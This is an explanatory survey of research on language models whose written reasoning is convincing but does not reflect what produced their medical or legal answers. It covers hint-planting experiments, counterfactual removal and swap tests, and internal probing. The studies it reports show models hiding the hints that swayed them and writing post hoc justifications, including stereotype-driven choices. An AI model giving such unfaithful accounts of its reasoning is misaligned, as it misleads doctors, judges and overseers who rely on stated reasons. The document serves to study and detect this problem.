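# Plausible but unfaithful AI explanations in medicine and law

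## What is a plausible but unfaithful rationale?

A plausible but unfaithful rationale is a set of reasons that convinces a competent reader but does not describe what produced the answer. The problem arises with artificial intelligence (AI), especially with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. Such a model can give reasons for a suggested diagnosis or a draft legal decision as easily as it writes the diagnosis or draft itself. Doctors and judges use stated reasons to check each other's work, and this check is of little use if the reasons had no part in the decision.

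In one invented case, a hospital's AI system reads a chest X-ray and reports pneumonia, citing a hazy patch in the lower right lung. The radiologist sees the haze and agrees. But the system relied on a marking that the hospital's portable scanner leaves in the corner of the image. Staff use that scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the marking and pneumonia often appeared together in the training data. The system would have reported pneumonia even if the lung had been clear. In another invented case, a court's AI system recommends that a judge refuse bail, citing the defendant's one missed hearing, lack of a steady job and risk of fleeing. But it based the recommendation on the defendant's postcode, and would have recommended release for a defendant with the same history and a different postcode.

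Everything in the two rationales may be true of the patient and the defendant, and a good doctor or judge might well have given the same reasons. The scanner marking is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to the disease or legal question. A model that uses such a pattern instead of the proper evidence is taking a shortcut.

### Terms

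A rationale is the set of reasons an AI system gives for an answer, either before or after the answer itself. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Users of earlier models got one by adding an instruction such as "think step by step". Reasoning models, which are newer, learn in training to write long chains of thought without being asked, usually in a separate passage before the reply.

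A rationale is plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports the factors that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four criteria. Causal relevance means that each stated step affects the answer. A step fails this test if someone could replace it with its negation and still get the same answer. Causal dependence means that the answer depends on the stated reasoning rather than something else, such as an ulterior motive. Completeness means that the rationale includes all the critical causes, though not every internal computation. Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

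Barez and colleagues call the four criteria jointly necessary, but concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly. That seems right. If a system recommended jail because of a postcode and gave the postcode as its reason, its rationale would be faithful, and a judge could immediately reject it.

Researchers disagree more about whether a faithful rationale must be complete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers often call a rationale unfaithful when it is only incomplete, meaning that it reports some real factors but omits others that mattered. Any short account of a very large computation has to leave things out. If the X-ray system had used both the haze and the marking but mentioned only the haze, its rationale would be incomplete. This distinction helps an engineer who has to repair the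 system, but it helps the radiologist less if the omitted factor decided the case.

Post hoc rationalisation means composing reasons to support an answer already reached on other grounds. A chain of thought can be post hoc even though the model writes it before the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) points out that this order does not show that the reasoning caused the answer. It adds that post hoc reasons can still be faithful. For example, a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance and explains afterwards how she knew may well name the right signs.

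People easily confuse an unfaithful rationale with other faults, any of which can occur alone. The table applies each to the pneumonia report.

| Fault | What goes wrong | In the X-ray case | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The conclusion is false | The patient does not have pneumonia | Further tests, or the course of the illness |
| Hallucinated fact | The model invents content, such as a finding or a court case | The report describes fluid around the lung; the image shows none | A look at the image |
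| Incomplete rationale | The stated reasons counted, but the text omits others that mattered | The system used the haze and the marking; the report mentions only the haze | Removing either one shifts the result |
| Unfaithful rationale | The stated reasons did not produce the answer | The haze is real, but the system used only the marking | Removing the haze changes nothing; removing the marking changes the answer |

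A careful reader can catch an invented finding by comparing the report with the image. But if every sentence of an unfaithful rationale is true and the argument is coherent, reading can't expose it. Detecting it requires a counterfactual test, which means changing one factor while holding the rest fixed to see whether the answer changes.

### Why language models write such text

Rationales can be unfaithful partly because of how language models compute. A model passes numbers through many layers, where many components work on the same problem at once. A chain of thought is a single line of argument, so it can describe at most one of these parallel routes. Barez and colleagues give an example from research that traced the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with a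 more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Its explanation did not have to report the internal computation that produced the answer. Much of the evidence about these mechanisms comes from small models, and Barez and colleagues caution that it may not carry over exactly to larger ones.

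Training is another reason models give plausible but unfaithful rationales. Turpin, Michael and colleagues note in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that the usual training objectives don't reward a model for accurately reporting why it gave an answer. Models learn from explanations that people wrote, and people leave out causes, misjudge their own motives and often write to persuade. Developers then commonly have human raters score the model's replies and train it to produce replies that score well. Raters can judge whether a reason is convincing but not whether it was the real one. A medical model would be under the same pressure. Radiologists write about lungs in their reports and hardly ever say they relied on a mark in the corner of the image, so a model that imitates those reports will write about lungs whatever it relied on.

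The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes a more mundane cause, which may matter more. Sentences in a chain of thought mostly serve to move the model towards an answer. Mentioning that a hint influenced the answer doesn't help with that, so the model leaves it out. On this account, a rationale can be unfaithful without any intention to deceive and without being purely post hoc.

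### The founding experiments

Turpin and colleagues provided the first well-known demonstration. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks, and planted a bias in the prompt. One version reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer but said they were curious to hear the model's view. The team then examined the questions on which the bias pointed to a wrong answer.

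Reordering the options cut accuracy by 18.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 4.7 for Claude 1.0. The suggested answer reduced accuracy more, by 36.3 and 30.6 points when the prompt contained no worked examples. (Barez and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 36-point drop to the reordering.) The team read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

The explanations changed to support whichever answer the model gave. One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude 1.0 wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. Under the biased prompt, it wrote that the phrase is uncommon in soccer and probably refers to a yard line in American football or golf. In a sample of 104 unfaithful explanations from the suggested-answer test, 73%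 supported the wrong answer and 15% had no obvious error.

An unfaithful rationale can affect the model's answer. When the prompt suggested an answer and included no worked examples, GPT-3.5 scored 39.5% when it answered directly and 23.3% when it first wrote a chain of thought. Writing out the reasoning led it to wrong answers that it would otherwise have avoided. This is better explained by the suggestion influencing the reasoning than by the model choosing an answer first and adding reasons afterwards.

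Another of their experiments is closer to the bail case. The models read short stories about two people, such as a Black man and a White woman, and were asked which one was trying to buy drugs. One person was fidgeting with their pockets and the other asked about prices. When the researchers swapped these clues, GPT-3.5 chose the Black man both times, and each time it justified the choice with whichever clue now belonged to him. If stereotypes had played no part, about half of such inconsistent pairs would have leaned towards the stereotype. The share was 59.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.5% for Claude 1.0 when the prompt did not warn against bias. The excess is modest, but someone who read only one of the two explanations could not have detected the bias.

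In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models by inserting six kinds of hint into exam questions, including a professor's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Young (2026) summarises the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

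Zaman and Srivastava object that a rationale that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They had three small models answer the same questions repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Further attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or in a pattern of marked options, which are the hints that most resemble a scanner marking. Researchers had therefore probably counted some incomplete rationales as unfaithful, but the objection does not apply to these last kinds of hint. Clinicians also normally read only one rationale, so they could miss a hint that another attempt would have mentioned.

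All of these tests planted something in the prompt, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) did not. It used 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and collected ten responses to each question. Giving the same answer to both questions in a pair is a contradiction. A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general leaning towards Yes or No on that type of question.

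For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. When the question was reversed, the correct answer was Yes, but the model still answered No in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs of questions, models gave the same film different release dates when the question was reversed.

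The rates ranged from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. These figures are compatible with the 25% that Chen and colleagues found for the same Claude model, because they counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, most of which contained nothing to mislead the model. Arcuschin and colleagues' test detects only one kind of inconsistency, and they stress that passing it does not prove a rationale faithful.

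Measurements inside the models suggested that the leaning towards Yes or No was partly present before the reasoning began, as post hoc rationalisation would predict. The team does not consider the matter settled, because changing the wording might also change which facts a model recalls. Training on human ratings cannot be the whole cause, since a Llama model without that training showed the pattern in 3.25% of pairs, compared with 2.09% for a related model that had it.

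### What newer models show

Newer models still leave out what influenced their answers, but how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the scoring method. Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained little of the difference.

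Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned it, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A hospital or court that shows its staff only the final answers would lose most of these disclosures.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness in Young's study, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and the two studies scored responses differently. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

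The forum post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports the widest comparison, covering thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. An automated system at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the work using a human's experimental design. Anthropic had written that several Claude models now used such hints too rarely for the test to work, but every model in the rerun still followed hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely mentioned them, although the earlier GPT-5 had been fairly faithful.

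Across all thirty models, the reasoning was more likely to disclose a wrong hint than a right one. If that carries over to medicine, a rationale would be least informative when a shortcut gives the correct diagnosis, which is also when nobody has reason to check it. However, the correct-hint results come from few questions, and the makers of the newest closed models release only summaries of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned some hints that the summaries left out. The post also did not replicate the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1, and its author is about 85% confident that its basic conclusions are accurate.

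*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts directly into models' chains of thought, such as a resolve to avoid naming Lincoln, and the models' answers shifted accordingly. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted thought in 35.3% of cases when it was reasonable and in 5.1% when it was blatantly improper. A chain of thought can therefore steer an answer even when the explanation that follows is unfaithful.

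### How far medical and legal research relies on the chain of thought

Barez and colleagues also measured how often research relies on the chain of thought being faithful. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and checked whether each paper's method or safety argument would fail if the text did not reflect the model's computation. In the 2026 version of their survey, 21.7% of the papers relied on faithfulness in this way. The share was 40% among medical papers (14 of 35) and 23% among papers on law and finance (3 of 13). Work of this kind includes systems that present a diagnosis with a chain of clinical reasoning, and prompts that lead a model through a legal syllogism before it predicts a judgment.

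The language model GPT-4o classified each paper from excerpts. A human reader classified 100 of the papers without seeing its labels, and the two were within one step of each other on a five-step scale for 80% of them. But GPT-4o put 10 of those 100 papers in the dependent group when the human did not, which suggests that the overall 21.7% is too high, perhaps by a lot. The counts for medical and legal papers are probably more accurate, because the team checked those papers further, both automatically and manually.

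The samples are still small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 56% for the medical share and from about 8% to 50% for law and finance, which is too wide to show whether lawyers' tools are better or worse than average. In an earlier version of the survey, Barez and colleagues counted 16 of 42 medical papers and 1 of 4 legal ones. The medical share was near 40% in both counts.

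## How can anyone test whether the stated reasons produced the answer?

Nobody can check a rationale against the model's real reasons, because no readable record of them exists. Researchers have no gold-standard measure of faithfulness, so they have to use proxies, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out. Most of these are counterfactual tests. The table applies the five main kinds of test to the invented pneumonia report, whose rationale cites a haze in the lung.

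| Test | What the tester does | Result that counts against the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | Adds a note that a colleague suspects heart failure | The diagnosis changes to heart failure, and the rationale does not mention the note |
| Remove a cited factor | Edits the haze out of the image | The system still reports pneumonia |
| Corrupt or cut the chain of thought | Deletes the sentence about the haze and makes the model answer from what is left | The system still reports pneumonia |
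| Swap the evidence | Replaces the haze with signs of a collapsed lung | The system still reports pneumonia |
| Decode the answer | Reads the model's internal state before it writes about the haze | The model has already settled on pneumonia |

### Planting a hint

One test is based on the hint experiments of Turpin, Chen and their colleagues. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, the tester records the model's answer, adds a hint towards a different option and keeps only the cases in which the model switches to that option. The rationale passes if it mentions the hint.

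Unlike the other tests, this design lets the tester know one cause of the answer in advance, though a model whose answers vary from run to run may also switch by chance. If the rationales rarely mention that cause, that is evidence they are unfaithful. But Barez and colleagues note that frequent mention does not show that the other stated steps mattered, or that the rationale names every important factor. The test also can't find a shortcut that nobody planted, so a model whose rationales often mention following a professor may still never mention a scanner marking.

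### Removing a cited factor

A more direct test is to remove the evidence that the rationale cites. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this with medical exam questions. They told each model to give up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. If the model's answer changed, they counted the step that cited that quotation as causal.

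The basic score for one case is the share of cited factors whose removal changes the answer. In an invented case, a model diagnoses a 58-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung and cites five factors.

| Factor removed | New answer | Changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden breathlessness | Blood clot in the lung | No |
| Hip operation two weeks ago | Pneumonia | Yes |
| Swollen left calf | Pneumonia | Yes |
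| Fast pulse | Blood clot in the lung | No |
| Low oxygen level | Blood clot in the lung | No |

Two of the five removals change the answer, so the score is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. A model's overall score, which Afolabi and colleagues call causal density, is the average over all its cases. If there are N cases, and case i cites Tᵢ factors, cᵢ of which change the answer when removed, the overall score is (1/N) × Σ(cᵢ/Tᵢ). If the same model cited four factors in a second case and none changed the answer when removed, its overall score would be (0.4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.2.

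The score counts any change in the answer, whether for better or worse. Afolabi and colleagues therefore also recorded how often removing a cited factor made a correct answer wrong and how often it made a wrong answer correct. They treat a higher number of corrections than new errors as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. That inference is doubtful, because if removing a factor corrects the answer, the factor had been affecting it, even though it was a bad reason.

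Blacking out text can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the missing finding. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made little difference, but they could not rule it out, and they recommend repeating the test with a neutral placeholder. More fundamentally, the score covers only the factors the model cites, so a model could score a perfect 1.0 and still have used a scanner marking it never mentioned.

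### Corrupting or cutting the chain of thought

A tester can also keep the question the same and edit the model's reasoning. Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain of thought with dots. If the answer stays the same, the words did not affect it. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests each sentence of a model's stated reasoning. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead the model to the same answer when shown alone. The score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), so it is high when every sentence matters and none is enough alone. Given a film review that read "very, very slow", OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences and judged the review negative. Deleting any one of them left the answer unchanged, and any one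 alone was enough to produce it, so necessity was 0%, sufficiency was 100% and the score was 0. MiniMax-M2.5, an open Chinese model, wrote nine sentences with a necessity of 44% and a sufficiency of 67%, for a score of about 0.15.

Editing one sentence of a model's reasoning and removing all of it can give opposite impressions of whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Kimi-K2.5, another open Chinese model, solved 2% of a set of maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first. Yet deleting a single sentence of its reasoning changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The model needed to write out some reasoning, but almost no particular sentence was essential. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the steps are interchangeable. Later sentences may instead repeat the results of earlier ones, so deleting one loses little.

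An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret when the evidence is still in the question. If a tester deletes "her calf is swollen" from the reasoning about the woman with the blood clot, the model can still read it in the case history. A changed answer is ambiguous too. Barez and colleagues point out that the edited reasoning may be text the model would never have written, and that the model may respond unpredictably for that reason alone.

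### Swapping the evidence or the legal authority

A swap replaces the cited factor with something else, so it leaves no gap in the text, and the tester can often predict how the answer should change. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) built a test of this kind for legal reasoning. They gave models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Then they kept the facts the same and asked about an unrelated article.

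In the researchers' example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model that applies the law should find a violation of Article 8, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. But in many real cases the correct verdict is the same for both articles, so an unchanged answer is not evidence either way. The researchers therefore also ran the test on only the cases where the correct verdicts differ.

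Models can change their verdicts for no legal reason, so the study included two controls. One reworded the question without changing its meaning, and the other named a made-up authority with no legal standing. Rewording alone changed up to 23% of verdicts, so a swap must change clearly more than that to count as evidence that a model responds to the law.

For US court decisions, the team replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text and the five possible holdings unchanged. A careful lawyer could often choose the right holding from that text alone, so a model that keeps its answer may have inferred it the same way. A changed answer shows that the model responded to the cited precedent, but the model may not have applied it in the way its rationale describes.

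### Decoding the answer from the model's internal states

A language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small program called a probe to predict the model's final answer from these numbers. They can also feed an intermediate hidden state directly into the model's output stage and see which word it ranks highest, a method called the logit lens. If either method reveals the final answer before the model begins its reasoning, the reasoning may be post hoc.

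In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning. The first used a probe, the second cut off the reasoning and forced the model to answer, and the third had a separate language model read the reasoning so far and report which answer it indicated, if any. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the written reasoning indicated the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that the models were working out the harder answers as they wrote.

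Sadhu and colleagues decoded the verdict after every sentence of a legal rationale. They define the point of commitment as the earliest sentence after which the decoded verdict never changes. If a model reached that point before it first named the legal authority, the citation would look like an afterthought. This never happened, but the models usually restated the article in their opening sentence, so the check was unlikely to detect such a case.

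A probe can also detect an answer that the model has not settled on. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles with several candidate answers and probed the model just before it first mentioned a wrong one. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. It identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance, so it was mostly detecting the next word. The pattern reversed when the team used a related model, exam questions and a different type of probe, and they could not tell which change was responsible. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that a probe can read an answer early even if the model does not yet favour it or later reasoning would overturn it.

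Changing a model's internal state gives stronger evidence than reading it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often decode whether a model would use an external tool before it began reasoning. They then pushed the hidden states towards the opposite decision, a technique called steering. This reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering also changed models' answers. The models then sometimes reasoned from false premises and sometimes reached conclusions that did not follow from their premises. However, steering may alter more than the intended decision. Reading and steering also both require access to a model's internals, which the makers of closed models do not give to hospitals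 or courts.

A simpler method checks which answer a model favours, and how strongly, before it reasons, and compares this with the reasoning it then writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that when Mistral-7B, a small open model, strongly favoured an answer beforehand, its reasoning was shorter and more likely to support that answer. This is a correlation, and the model may have strongly favoured an answer simply because the question was easy.

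### Is an omitted hint unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava's objection, that the hint test mistakes incomplete rationales for unfaithful ones, rests partly on the chance of nearly 90%, for one small model, that at least one of 16 attempts mentions the professor's hint. (They describe the extra attempts as a larger inference budget.)

The chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts can be high even if any single rationale seldom mentions the hint. If each attempt had an independent 0.13 probability of mentioning it, that chance would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A high figure across 16 attempts therefore shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that any one rationale is likely to.

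Zaman and Srivastava also ran stronger experiments. They replaced rationales that had failed the hint test with dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for one small model. Another test trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and then checks whether its answer changes. By that measure, at least half of the testable rationales from the same model contained a step that affected the answer.

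They also used causal mediation analysis to separate two ways a hint can affect the answer. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain of thought the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the question but inserted the chain of thought the model had written after seeing it. In both cases, they measured how much the probability of the hinted answer rose. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, even though the chains of thought did not mention the professor, so the hint was acting partly through the written reasoning. When the hint was an answer in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally stronger, which fits post hoc rationalisation better.

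These results depend on an automated judge that was bad at recognising mentions of a hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test and the forgetting test on rationales that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. To meet their completeness criterion, an explanation need only include the critical causes, and a hint that reversed the answer would normally be one. They call a chain of thought causal if its steps contributed to the answer, and faithful only if it also names the other important causes.

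The mediation results fit this distinction. Suppose that in the invented bail case, the defendant's postcode leads the model to describe one missed hearing as a pattern of evasion, and this description leads it to recommend refusing bail. The chain of thought helped produce the recommendation, so it is not purely post hoc, but a judge reading it would not learn that the postcode had influenced the recommendation.

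### When several findings each suffice

Tests that remove one piece of evidence at a time can fail when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack from three findings: a typical pattern on the heart tracing, a high level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and a blocked artery on a scan. If any one of these is enough for the model, removing just one never changes the diagnosis. The model scores 0 out of 3 for removals that change its answer, although it used all three findings. A model that ignored the findings and relied on the name of the referring clinic would get the same score.

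Removing the findings together would tell these models apart, since the first should then drop the diagnosis and the second should keep it. But three findings can be removed in 7 combinations, five in 31, and twenty in over a million. Afolabi and colleagues removed only one step at a time, so they describe their scores as a lower bound on causal influence.

The model itself can also have redundant internal routes to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe research showing that when one route is blocked, another can take over. In their example, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12".

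Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain scores close to zero. They reason that if a model had k independent routes to its answer, deleting one step would disrupt at most 1/k of them, so a score of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes. This argument fails because two routes are enough to produce a score of zero. If each route is sufficient on its own, disrupting one leaves the answer unchanged.

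One of their experiments shows how much the score depends on the question. They gave models short texts containing either one cue or conflicting cues, such as a review that praised the story and condemned the acting. When the cues conflicted, the share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. For MiniMax-M2.5 it stayed near 100%. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) also found more redundancy in reasoning about easy questions (0.58 on its measure) than about hard ones (0.34).

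A low score on an easy case is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the evidence it cited, or it may have had more evidence than it needed. Finely balanced cases are more informative because a single finding should be able to change the decision. But hard cases create a different problem if they lead the model to write more. In *How Much Thinking is Enough? (2026)*, at most 8.9% of individual steps in mathematical reasoning were essential, and for three of the four models the share was lower on the harder problems, probably because each step contributes less when the reasoning is longer.

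### How the result depends on the measure

The result of a test depends on how researchers score it, even when the responses are the same. Young compared three automated scoring methods that differed in what they counted as acknowledging a hint. A list of 38 word patterns detected an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the responses. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models reviewed the cases that the patterns had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% of the responses as acknowledging it.

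The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the panel method found 97.3% of rationales faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 found 53.9%. In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also chose B. The word patterns count this as acknowledging the hint because it mentions the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason.

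Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better suited to medicine and law. Because the model had given a different answer without the hint, an explanation that presents B as independently reached is probably untrue, and it could falsely reassure a doctor or judge.

The choice of method also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to check which method was most accurate.

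Different tests can disagree even more sharply. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models and found that one acknowledged hints more often, while the other's answers shifted more when the chain of thought was absent. The first test measures whether a model discloses a hint and the second measures how much it depends on its written reasoning, and a model can do either without doing much of the other. For the hint test, Young recommends using at least two scoring methods and publishing the range, which for these 12 models together would be 69.7% to 82.6%.

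## Do medical language models use the findings they cite?

When researchers remove a finding that a medical language model has cited, the model usually keeps its answer. In the removal test described in the previous section, Afolabi and colleagues found that only about 10% of cited steps changed the answer when removed. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports 23.3% for cited concepts. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details instead of removing them. In 72.9% of cases the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

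These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Exam questions often contain more information than a reader needs, so a good doctor would often have kept the same answer. Misleading hints, and edits that should have changed the diagnosis, give clearer evidence of a problem.

| Study | Models | Questions | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions | Blacked out cited text, added hints, moved the correct option |
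| Bolla and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and five open models, two of them medical | 150 from MedQA | Deleted cited concepts |
| Xu and colleagues | 11 open models and three closed ones | 200 from each of four medical question sets | Changed age, sex or severity, or negated a finding; also edited the reasoning |

### Removing a cited finding

The three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. Removing a cited step changed the answer 10% of the time for GPT-5, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. For GPT-5, a removal made a correct answer wrong 5% of the time and a wrong answer correct 31% of the time. But GPT-5 got only eight questions wrong, so the 31% is an unreliable estimate, and for the other two models the difference between these two rates could be due to chance.

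Blacking out a phrase may not remove the finding it describes. One of the team's own examples describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. The test blacked out the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. A model that relied entirely on the infections could still have given the same answer.

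Bolla and colleagues had each model answer a question and list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Deleting a cited concept changed the answer 21.2% of the time when the model had been right, compared with 39.8% when it had been wrong. The gap was widest for MiniMax-M2.5, at 9% compared with 41%. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut and then justify it with plausible clinical language.

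Redundancy, as in the earlier heart attack example, would produce the same pattern if typical cases offer several sufficient findings and harder cases depend on only one. MiniMax scored 0.035 on questions that most models answered correctly and 0.382 on the hardest ones, of which there were only 23. These scores fit both redundancy and the shortcut explanation, since a shortcut works best on typical cases.

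Random variation is a third possible cause. Suppose a model is asked the same question repeatedly and answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Two attempts will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so the model could score 0.48 even if the deletions had no effect. For a model that answers A 95% of the time, the figure is 9.5%. Models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong, so chance alone could raise the score for wrong answers. Bolla and colleagues did find that the score fell as answers became more consistent, with a correlation of −0.466. They interpret this as evidence of stable shortcuts but report no control in which they repeated the unedited question.

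The paper's worked example adds to the doubt. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts in explaining its answer about a newborn with a heart defect, and the test counted three as causal. Two of those three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", do not appear in the printed summary of the case. If they were also missing from the full question, deleting them left the question unchanged, and the new answers came from random variation.

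The shortcut explanation may still be right for some questions, but these results do not favour it over the other two. A better test would delete all the cited findings together and compare the result with asking the unchanged question again. It would also record the model's probability for each option, because the current tests count a finding as unused whenever the answer stays the same, even if deleting the finding lowers the probability of that answer from 95% to 60%.

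Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, repeated runs of a single model also shared only about 3% to 14% of their cited concepts, so much of the difference between models may be in wording, such as "fast pulse" in one list and "tachycardia" in another.

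### Changing a clinical detail

In one example, Xu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that affects people who live at high altitude for years. The model's new reasoning began by describing mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", and it chose acetazolamide again. That may still be the best of the four options, but the reasoning is about the wrong illness.

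An unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model missed the edit, because a model that read the edit carefully would usually give the same answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. Xu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail. The table gives the results for 10,615 edits across the 11 open models.

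| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

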